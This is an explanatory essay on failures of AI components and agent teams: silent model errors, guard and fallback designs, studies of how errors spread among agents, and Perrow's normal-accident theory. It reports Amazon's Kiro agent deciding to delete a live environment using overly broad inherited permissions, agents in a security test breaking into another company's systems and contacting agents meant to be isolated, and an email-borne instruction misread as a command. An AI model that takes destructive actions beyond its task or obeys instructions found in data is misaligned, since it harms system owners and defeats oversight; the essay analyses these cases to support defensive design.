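Most backups take over when a part crashes, stops responding or returns something unreadable. A learned component can be badly wrong without doing any of these. Suppose a grid company uses a model to forecast electricity demand. If the model crashes, the company's software switches to last week's figures. But if the model forecasts 900 megawatts and the true demand is 1,100, the software uses the forecast because it looks like any other. If the model crashes five times a year and makes 20 bad forecasts, a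 backup that works after every crash still handles only five of the 25 failures.

People may not notice either. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term *calibration debt* for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. They argue that the gap grows as satisfactory answers accumulate, because serious errors may be too rare to correct it. If one answer in 1,000 is badly wrong, a clerk who handles 20 a day will see one about every ten weeks, and may have stopped checking by then.

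Engineers can detect a silent failure only by comparing the component's output or behaviour with something else. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can warn of trouble before an accident. For example, a self-driving car might be required to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety argument behind it is probably wrong.

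### Cloudflare's bot-detection file

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 included both a crash and a silent failure, with the same cause. Cloudflare uses a model to score each request to its customers' websites by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model reads a *feature file*, which lists the traits it should consider. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) explained what went wrong:

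1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database that produced the file.
2. The query that built the list didn't specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicate entries.
3. The file grew to more than 200 features, the most that the traffic-handling software could load. The model normally used about 60.
4. The software had no proper handling for this error and crashed, so visitors to many websites saw error pages.

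Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit its own figures, since twice 60 is only 120.

The permissions change reached the database gradually, so good and bad files alternated at first, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down too. They restored an old file at 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

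Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash. It gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also turned away many real visitors. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

The failure was in the data and software that feed the model, not in anything the model had learned. It became a major outage because the traffic software couldn't work without the bot detector, although most websites could have managed without bot scores for a few hours. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two places where the company could have contained the failure. The code that read the file could have fallen back on safe default values, and the traffic software could have let requests through when the bot detector failed.

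Cloudflare also had a circular dependency. Its login page used Turnstile, its own test for telling people from bots, which had stopped working, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings to work around the outage.

On 5 December another change sent to the whole network at once disrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that it had finished the repairs. Most changes to settings now go out in stages, and the system reverses them automatically if problems appear. If the software can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets traffic through without a score. The company also gave staff backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April.

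These repairs should stop another unreadable file. But a readable file with the wrong contents would still load, and might not cause the errors that halt a staged rollout. To catch it, Cloudflare would have to monitor the scores, for example by checking for a sudden jump in the share of requests that the model labels as bots.

Letting traffic through when a check stops working is called *failing open*. It keeps websites available, but an attacker who can crash the bot detector can get past it. For a bank's fraud check, it may be better to *fail closed* and hold the payment until the check works again.

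### Waymo's remote assistants

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up. Some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

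The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area. Some other accounts give a figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently by counting each stoppage as a separate car. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency hotline.

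Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A team that size could quickly fall behind, as a hypothetical example shows. If each assistant needs half a minute per request, 70 can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, the fleet sends only 50 a minute. But if 800 of the cars start asking every five minutes, the total rises to almost 200.

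By Waymo's account, a shared support service failed, and the driving software worked as designed. Stopping to ask for help is a reasonable fallback for one car, but the blackout was a common cause that made hundreds of cars need help at once. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* offers a different explanation, that the mobile network also failed and cut the cars off from Waymo. Hiring more assistants would reduce a backlog but wouldn't help a car that can't reach them.

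Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut so that cars can cross dark intersections without requesting confirmation, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent a backlog of requests, but it removes a second check in unusual conditions, and a mistaken alert could affect every car that receives it.

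Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, the engineer Philip Koopman says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. That would be a harder test than a power outage, because an earthquake could also damage roads and the mobile network.

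### Checking what a model proposes

A guard can catch some wrong answers that look plausible. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend separating generation from authorization, so that the model only proposes an action and something outside the model decides whether to allow it. A simplified power grid shows how this works.

Suppose a city uses 900 megawatts. It has a local power station that can produce up to 450 and two identical lines that bring in power from elsewhere, each with a limit of 500. Imported power is cheaper, so a model that tries to minimize cost proposes producing only 200 megawatts locally. A rule-based checker then applies the N-1 rule by calculating what would happen if either line or the power station failed:

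| Setting | Local power | Imports | If one line fails | If the station fails | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's proposal | 200 MW | 350 MW on each line | 700 MW on the other line | 450 MW on each line | Reject |
| Fallback rule | 400 MW | 250 MW on each line | 500 MW on the other line | 450 MW on each line | Accept |

The model's proposal would work as long as nothing broke, so an operator might see nothing wrong with it. The checker rejects the proposal because losing one line would overload the other. The grid then follows a fallback rule that involves no AI. It imports 500 megawatts and produces the rest locally. This costs more, but the grid can survive any one of the three failures.

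A real checker has to calculate voltages and the flow of power through many lines, but it still doesn't need information about how the model reached its answer. Engineers can test the checker separately and keep using it when they replace the model.

The checker should use measurements that don't come from the model, because wrong data can lead it to accept an unsafe setting. If the checker takes the figure of 900 megawatts from the model's own forecast and the city actually uses 1,000, the accepted setting will import 600 megawatts, and the loss of one line will overload the other.

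The fallback has limits too. If the city needs 1,000 megawatts, the rule calls for 500 from a station that can produce only 450. No setting is acceptable unless the operator disconnects 50 megawatts of demand, so someone has to decide in advance whose power to cut. The checker would also accept a safe but wasteful proposal, such as running the station at 450 megawatts when 400 is enough.

### Limiting a component's authority

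Engineers can also limit how much a component can do before anyone checks it. If the grid model can change the station's output by at most 20 megawatts every five minutes, a mistaken change of 200 megawatts takes about 50 minutes to complete. This gives operators time to notice the mistake, but the limit also slows the model when a fast response would help.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest matching the limits to the risk. A system could carry out low-risk actions automatically, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones and require an independent check for high-risk ones. Waymo's experience shows a weakness in relying on human confirmation, because a company needs enough people to handle the requests on its busiest day.

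The right limits depend on where the component works. McDermid and colleagues compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, designers have to limit the force it uses when it touches people. In the factory, the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near.

Regulators can also set limits. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on its freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

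### Handing control to something simpler

A series of small, acceptable actions can lead to danger, so checking each action separately may not be enough. The *Simplex* arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, monitors the state of the whole system. A complex controller normally runs the system, but when the system nears a safety limit, a small decision program hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified much more thoroughly.

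The handover has to happen early enough for the simple controller to work. Suppose a learned controller manages a water tank that overflows at 10 metres, and the level can rise by at most 0.5 metres a minute. If the decision program checks the level every two minutes and the inlet valve takes one minute to close, the water could rise for three minutes before the valve stops it. The simple controller therefore has to take over at

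10 − 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 8.5 metres

Below the handover level, the learned controller can make any mistake with the inlet valve without causing an overflow. Checking every ten seconds would raise that level to about 9.4 metres and let the learned controller control the valve over a wider range of water levels. The guarantee doesn't depend on the learned controller, but it still depends on the engineers' assumptions about the tank. If a storm can make the water rise by a metre a minute, for example, a handover at 8.5 metres could come too late.

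The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. A water tank can stay safe with its inlet closed, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its simple controller must be able to fly and land it. Waymo's cars could stop, but stopping in an intersection was not safe for everyone else.

Like any idle safeguard, the fallback needs regular tests. Putting it in control under supervision tests it and lets staff practise. The fallback must also have enough capacity. A company that replaces all but five of its 100 telephone clerks with a chatbot can't rely on those five when the chatbot fails.

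### Should engineers trust the model or the guard?

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to making systems that contain AI safe. In the *dependability* approach, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can verify. In the *trustworthiness* approach, they try to make the AI itself reliable through careful training, internal safeguards and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the first, but regard the two as ends of a spectrum and think many systems need both.

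Their main argument for simpler guards is that engineers can get stronger evidence that a simple program is reliable. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without a failure. If they have also examined its design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test can support a prediction of about 10n hours without a failure. Engineers can examine a short program this thoroughly, but they don't understand the workings of a large neural network well enough to do the same. Auditing a model doesn't yet solve this problem, because auditors miss many hidden behaviours.

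Bloomfield and Rushby also criticize some work on trustworthiness for not matching the evidence to the possible harm. They cite developers who warn of existential risks but rely on testing and on teams that try to make the model misbehave. They expect such risks to require stronger evidence than aircraft software does.

The best argument for improving the AI is that a guard can enforce only the rules someone has written about things it can measure. The grid checker can prevent an overload, but no similar rule can check whether a model has summarized a patient's medical history correctly. A guard also can't make a poor model useful. If the checker rejects nine proposals out of ten, the grid runs on the fallback rule most of the time, and the company gets little benefit from the model.

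The case for relying mainly on the guard is strong in systems such as power grids and water tanks, where instruments can measure how close the system is to danger. A better model still helps, because the guard has to intervene less often. Where nobody can write down what a dangerous output looks like, developers have to depend more on the model and limit the harm it can do.

### When the guard needs AI to see

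Some guards can't work without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a drone that must stay inside a certain area with a self-driving car. The drone needs only an ordinary navigation system to detect when it is about to leave the area and an ordinary guidance system to turn it back. A guard on the car has to locate pedestrians, and finding them in camera images usually requires machine learning. If the guard uses the same perception system as the car, it won't detect a pedestrian that the car has missed.

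In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, so it never correctly predicted where she was going. A guard with a perfect rule against hitting pedestrians wouldn't have helped if it had relied on the same classifications.

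One solution is a simple guard that uses conventional software, such as a radar system that brakes when something is in the way. Engineers can verify such a guard more easily than the AI component, but it covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

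A simple guard may also brake too often. Suppose that once every million kilometres a car makes a dangerous mistake that the guard can catch, and that once every 50,000 kilometres the guard brakes for no good reason. The guard will then brake unnecessarily 20 times for each mistake it catches, and each time it could cause a rear-end collision.

A second AI perception system, with different sensors or training data, might catch some of the first system's mistakes. But designers can't assume that the two fail independently, because AI models often make the same errors.

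Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest using several layers, as nuclear plants do. These plants have a normal control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits while it continues to run, and a shutdown system that engineers verify most thoroughly. In a car, the main AI might recognize a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A conventional emergency system would detect only an obstacle and brake hard. A second AI system, designed for caution, could change lanes before the emergency brake was needed.

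If the main AI alone would trigger the emergency brake once every 1,000 kilometres, and the cautious system prevented 95% of these cases, the brake would act only once every 20,000 kilometres. The cautious system doesn't have to be extremely reliable, because the emergency system can still act when the cautious one fails. But this applies only to dangers that the emergency system can detect. For a sideways collision that it can't detect, safety still depends on the two AI systems.

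Designers could also give the car several simple guards for different conditions. One might use radar and the brakes in slow traffic, while another might scan further ahead and reduce speed on a highway. If the part that chooses between them misidentified the conditions, it could select the wrong guard.

Changing the task may be easier. An automated shuttle that shares the road with cars and pedestrians needs advanced perception. If it runs on its own enclosed track, a much simpler guard can keep it safe, but the city has to build the track.

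### Rules for AI in infrastructure

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and electrical switches. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to include failsafe mechanisms, so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. The guidance is advisory and doesn't require a particular number of backups.

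Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they can choose other methods. Systems that continue to learn in use must also be designed to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the grid model might qualify. Article 15 probably wouldn't have applied directly to either of the two failures described above,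 even if they had happened in Europe. The Act doesn't treat components used only for cybersecurity as safety components, and it leaves the detailed requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation.

Technical standards give more detail about how to build guards. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements, covers both the use of AI inside safety functions and the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. Bloomfield and Rushby point to F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, which supports using conventional software to check a complex function while it runs. They also cite UL 4600, a standard that sets extensive requirements for safety performance indicators in autonomous products. A company that follows it has to look for warning signs during normal operation, when a silent failure might otherwise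 go unnoticed.

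## How do errors spread between AI agents, and what stops them?

A guard can block a dangerous action by one component, but AI agents that work together also pass errors to one another in messages that look normal. In experiments, an error does the most damage when every agent receives it. Checks between agents help, but they add a lot of work.

### One mistake, three agents

Suppose an employee asks a team of AI agents to close the customer accounts that nobody has used since 2023:

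1. The first agent misreads the request and writes the instruction "close accounts opened before 2023".
2. The second agent finds those accounts and closes them, exactly as instructed.
3. The third agent compares the closed accounts with the instruction, finds that they match and reports success.

Only the first agent made a mistake, and every record after it is consistent. The third agent could have caught the error by checking the employee's request, unless it misread the request in the same way, which is a real risk when all three agents run on the same model.

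Errors can travel between agents by four main routes:

- **Messages.** One agent's output becomes another's instructions, as in the example.
- **Shared memory.** An agent saves a wrong fact, and other agents use it later. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that such notes can become "silently authoritative", because the conversation that produced them has gone.
- **Shared tools.** An agent changes a file or a setting that others rely on, without sending them any message.
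- **Delegated permissions.** An agent acts with the access rights of the person or agent that gave it the task, so a small misunderstanding can delete a database.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has 20 steps and each is right 95% of the time, all 20 will be right 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The chance of failure is then 64% for the whole task, about 13 times the 5% chance for one step. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that n agents with independent errors can multiply the chance of failure by at most n, so the limit here is 20 times.

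Checking each step improves the odds. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and d the chance that a check catches and corrects it. For n steps,

P(all right) = (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

With a 5% error rate per step (e = 0.05) and a check that catches 80% of errors, the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time. But language models often make the same mistakes as each other. If half of the errors are ones the checker would also make, and it misses all of those but still catches 80% of the rest, it catches only 40% overall, and the success rate falls to 54%.

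Agents that share misconceptions also tend to make errors on the same tasks. More than 36% of unchecked tasks may then succeed, but when a task fails, the agents will agree on the wrong answer.

### What goes wrong in practice

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They closely analysed 150 records and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. In a version of the study with just over 200 records, specification problems made up 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents 37% and poor checking of the result 21%, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

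The second group includes agents that don't ask for clarification and agents that ignore what other agents send them. Testing each agent alone would probably miss these failures. But the shares don't measure how often one agent's error caused another's, and the records come from models that are now at least a year old.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents worked together on a forecast. In one, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticized one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

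### Does the arrangement of the agents matter?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a *decentralized* team, the agents debate. In a *centralized* team, a coordinator agent hands out the work and checks it. A *hybrid* team has a coordinator and also lets the other agents message one another.

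| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Extra reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 515% |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work their errors caused. It is not a ratio of failure rates. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and a single agent failed on 53.4%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often.

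Kim and colleagues also tested whether error amplification predicted team performance. Its direct effect was not statistically significant after they controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency. But they used a single amplification value for each arrangement across all six sets of tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of the arrangement's other features.

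The coordinator did catch errors. Agents working alone left out necessary information in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% in centralized teams. Yet centralized teams completed no more tasks than single agents and took almost four times as many turns. All the arrangements had the same total text budget, so text used for coordination left less for the task.

The results depended more on the type of task than these averages show. Centralized teams completed 63% of the financial tasks, compared with 35% for single agents, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning game based on Minecraft, the single agent completed 57% of the tasks and independent teams only 17%. One agent could find a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, but a team split these steps into separate jobs and had to coordinate them. If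 a task can't be split into parts that agents can do separately, using one agent avoids the hand-overs.

### Planting errors on purpose

The comparison of teams does not show how a particular error spreads. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* by inserting false information into six kinds of team. The teams answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers gave the false information either to one agent or to every agent that read the shared input, and ran the same questions without it for comparison.

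Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when the agents shared it. Voting or debate does little against a shared error because it is a common cause of failure. In one arrangement, a mesh of connected agents, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

The study used three openly available models, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. The largest was the most accurate when no error was planted, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents shared a planted error.

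Yu and colleagues also tried to use measurements of each agent to predict how far an error would spread. In simplified form, they assume that each agent passes on a fixed share of the error it receives. If three agents in a chain pass on 80%, 50% and 50%, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of the original error remains at the end. If the first agent also sends its message to a second middle agent that passes on 50%, and the last agent reads both middle agents' messages, the two routes add up to 40%.

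The method ranked the test conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured spread, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the connections between agents. It was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting how far errors would spread, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. The method may therefore be more useful for deciding which arrangement or agent to worry about than for estimating how much damage an error will do.

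### How false claims take hold

Agents that exchange messages over several rounds can turn one false claim into an agreed fact. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled this like the spread of an infection. Let β be the chance that an agent holding the false claim passes it to a given neighbour in one round. If m of an agent's neighbours hold the claim, then

P(the agent adopts it) = 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

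Let δ be the chance that an agent drops the claim again in one round. The researchers planted a false claim in teams with different connections and estimated both values from what followed:

| Connections | β | δ | Agents with the false claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| In layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| In layers, with links within each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
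| Decentralized | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Each link in the decentralized teams was less likely to pass on the false claim than a link in the other teams, but the agents had more links. An agent with three neighbours that hold the claim has a 75% chance of adopting it in one round. The values of δ are all close to zero, so agents almost never dropped a false claim after adopting it.

An error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. If n agents all read one another's messages, ρ is n − 1. With five such agents and the decentralized values, βρ is 1.48 and δ is only 0.025. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (δ = 1), it would spread at first. If δ stayed at 0.025, the agents would have to be about 60 times less likely to pass the claim on to stop it from growing.

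Central agents had the worst results here, but in Kim and colleagues' study, teams with a central agent amplified errors the least of the four kinds of team. One likely reason is that the coordinator in that study checked the other agents' work. A central agent that only passes messages on can send one agent's error to all the rest. A coordinator is also a single point of failure, because its own errors can reach every other agent directly.

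### Would newer models do better?

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of their own, but the largest Qwen model's losses suggest that this doesn't protect them against false information from a source they have been told to use.

Better models may also make teams less useful. Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent could complete about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more agents tended to make the results worse. This pattern held in about 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on two programming and computer-administration benchmarks. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more sets of tasks, though developers may also give teams larger budgets than the experiment allowed.

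### Amazon's Kiro outage

Agents can also damage infrastructure directly when they have permission to change it. In mid-December 2025, an AWS service went down after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The *Financial Times* reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needed approval from two people before it deployed a change, but it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions.

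Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the incident affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

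The two accounts are compatible on the main point. As a fault tree, the outage needed both a decision to delete the environment (D) and permissions that allowed it (P):

T = D AND P

The press account emphasizes the agent's decision to delete the environment, while Amazon emphasizes the agent's overly broad permissions, but removing either would have prevented the outage. Amazon's reply doesn't mention the deletion, and it calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But overly broad permissions can do no harm for years if nobody is likely to use them destructively, so the risk also depends on how often an agent chooses a drastic solution.

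Fixing the permissions is still the more dependable remedy. An engineer can check whether a role allows deletion, but can't test what an agent will decide in every situation. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In March, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about several outages, some of which the *Financial Times* linked to AI-assisted coding.

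### Checks at each hand-over

An ordinary program can check some of what one agent passes to the next. *Maat* (2026) proposes rules that test whether all the required information is there, whether names and other details still match earlier messages, and whether an agent has stayed within its role. The paper maps these rules to the failure types of Cemri and colleagues, but it claims only "conceptual coverage", not that the rules prevented the failures. In the customer accounts example, a check for missing information would have passed the wrong instruction. To catch the error, a check would have had to compare the instruction with the original request.

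Xie and colleagues tested a program that tracks where each claim came from and steps in when a false one begins to spread. They planted an error in each run, and the program kept it out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The researchers designed both the attack and the defence, so the program might do less well against errors they didn't expect.

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest checkpoints that send a model's output to a person when the model is very uncertain. Their chapter sets out research problems and doesn't test the idea. Such a checkpoint would miss a misreading the model is confident about, and errors of that kind spread furthest without anyone noticing.

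If a check finds a wrong result, somebody still has to find the agent responsible. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues deliberately disabled one agent in each team and allowed a repair to only one. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most identified the disabled agent only 43% of the time, because an agent that receives bad input also produces bad output. Their method subtracts the part of the change that an agent inherited from others, and it identified the disabled agent 77% of the time. Repairing the agents it chose raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an undamaged team.

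### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

Checks will miss some errors, so designers also have to limit what a wrong instruction can do. An agent should have only the permissions its current task requires, even if the person using it has many more. For example, an agent that summarizes sales data should be able to read the database but not change it. If it misunderstands an instruction, it may then write a bad summary, but it can't delete customer records.

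Narrow permissions can fail if one agent can ask another to act for it. Suppose an agent that can only read email finds a message containing the words "delete the old customer records" and passes them to a second agent that manages the database. The second agent may treat the text as an instruction from the first. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that many AI systems don't reliably distinguish information from instructions. They recommend that a system fail closed, or refuse to act, when an instruction's source is unclear. In this example, the database would reject the deletion unless the original user had asked for it, regardless of what the two agents had written.

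Making actions reversible gives people time to notice a mistake. If "delete" moves an account to a separate store for 30 days, the company can restore accounts that its agents closed by mistake. The mistake is harder to undo if other agents have already sent refunds or cancelled orders because the accounts were closed. Undoing those actions requires a record of what each agent did and why, which Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so it makes sense to delay them until other checks have finished.

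Xing and Lin also propose returning a system to an earlier safe state, but as a subject for research. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, lists cascading failures, poisoned memory and the abuse of agents' permissions among the ten main risks for AI agents. The list helps developers decide what to protect against, but it doesn't measure how well any protection works.

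### Limits on spending and speed

Some agents fail by repeating the same action too many times. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 documented incidents that include runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets.

Suppose two agents keep sending a document back to each other for correction. If each exchange costs 5 cents and takes ten seconds, they will spend $432 a day. A $20 spending limit would stop them after 400 exchanges, which would take a little over an hour.

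The spending limit has to cover the whole task. If every agent can start two more, there will be more than 2,000 agents after ten rounds, and a limit of $20 each would let them spend over $40,000. A limit on actions per minute works similarly and gives other systems time to cope. Neither limit would have stopped Kiro, since one cheap command can delete an environment.

### Separate memory

Giving each agent its own memory prevents one agent's wrong note from reaching all the others. The experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this indirectly, because errors that reached one agent did much less damage than errors the agents shared. But it tested shared input, not stored memory, which can also carry an error from one task to the next. Where agents have to share a memory, developers can at least record which agent wrote each note and make notes expire.

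*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and keep their information private. These agents avoid some failures of shared systems, such as losing a common conversation history, but separate memory creates other problems. An agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or it may pass on a task with a different scope from the one it received.

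The agents also have to be truly separate. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, investigators found that agents supposedly isolated from one another had been in contact. Developers can check for hidden contact by giving one agent a harmless made-up phrase and searching the other agents' messages and files for it. If the phrase turns up, the agents are connected, though they may still have routes they haven't yet used if it doesn't.

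## Are cascading failures in complex systems inevitable?

Developers who separate their AI agents can't be sure they have found every route between the agents. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the designers of many dangerous technologies faced a similar problem, with no complete solution. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. The evidence since then supports the weaker claim that better design can make such accidents much rarer, but nobody can rule them out in a system whose interactions they don't fully understand.

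### Perrow's argument

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the command to close had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

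His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Small failures happen in every system, and nobody can prevent them all.
2. In some systems, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. Perrow called this *interactive complexity*.
3. In some systems, there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. He called this *tight coupling*.
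4. Extra safeguards add parts, and these can interact in new ways.
5. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have some accidents that no design can prevent.

Complexity and coupling can vary separately, so Perrow placed systems on a chart with four corners:

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear plant |

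Workers can stop an assembly line to fix a problem. Nobody can stop the water when a dam breaks, but engineers understand what will happen next. A university's departments affect one another in odd ways, but a cancelled lecture can take place the following week. Operators of a nuclear plant may have only minutes to understand a problem they have never seen before.

Perrow also saw an organisational problem in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Their complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while their tight coupling requires central control and immediate obedience. He doubted that one organisation could provide both.

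Perrow calls accidents "normal" when they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Suppose each nuclear plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year. One plant would take about 6,900 years to reach a 50% chance of having had a serious accident, but with 400 plants, the chance of at least one would reach 50% in about 17 years. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies and modify others.

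### Do safeguards defeat themselves?

The fourth premise has good support. The publisher's summary of Perrow's book cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the 1986 meltdown. In a talk about AI agents, Woods (2025) listed findings from aviation, including that automation compensating for a fault in other automation can put an aircraft into a state even harder for the crew to recover from.

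But a safeguard can introduce new dangers and still be worth having. Suppose a plant without safeguards has a 1% chance of an accident per year. Each safeguard stops 90% of those accidents, but every pair of safeguards adds a 0.01% chance of a new kind of accident. With n safeguards,

risk ≈ 1% × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01% × n(n − 1)/2

In an invented example, one safeguard lowers the risk to 0.1% and two lower it to 0.02%, but a third raises it to 0.031%. If designers separate the safeguards better, so that the interaction between each pair adds only 0.001%, the best number of safeguards becomes three and the risk falls to 0.004%. The premise therefore implies that safeguards can't bring the risk to zero, and that beyond some point it is better to reduce the interactions than to add more safeguards.

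### The high-reliability reply

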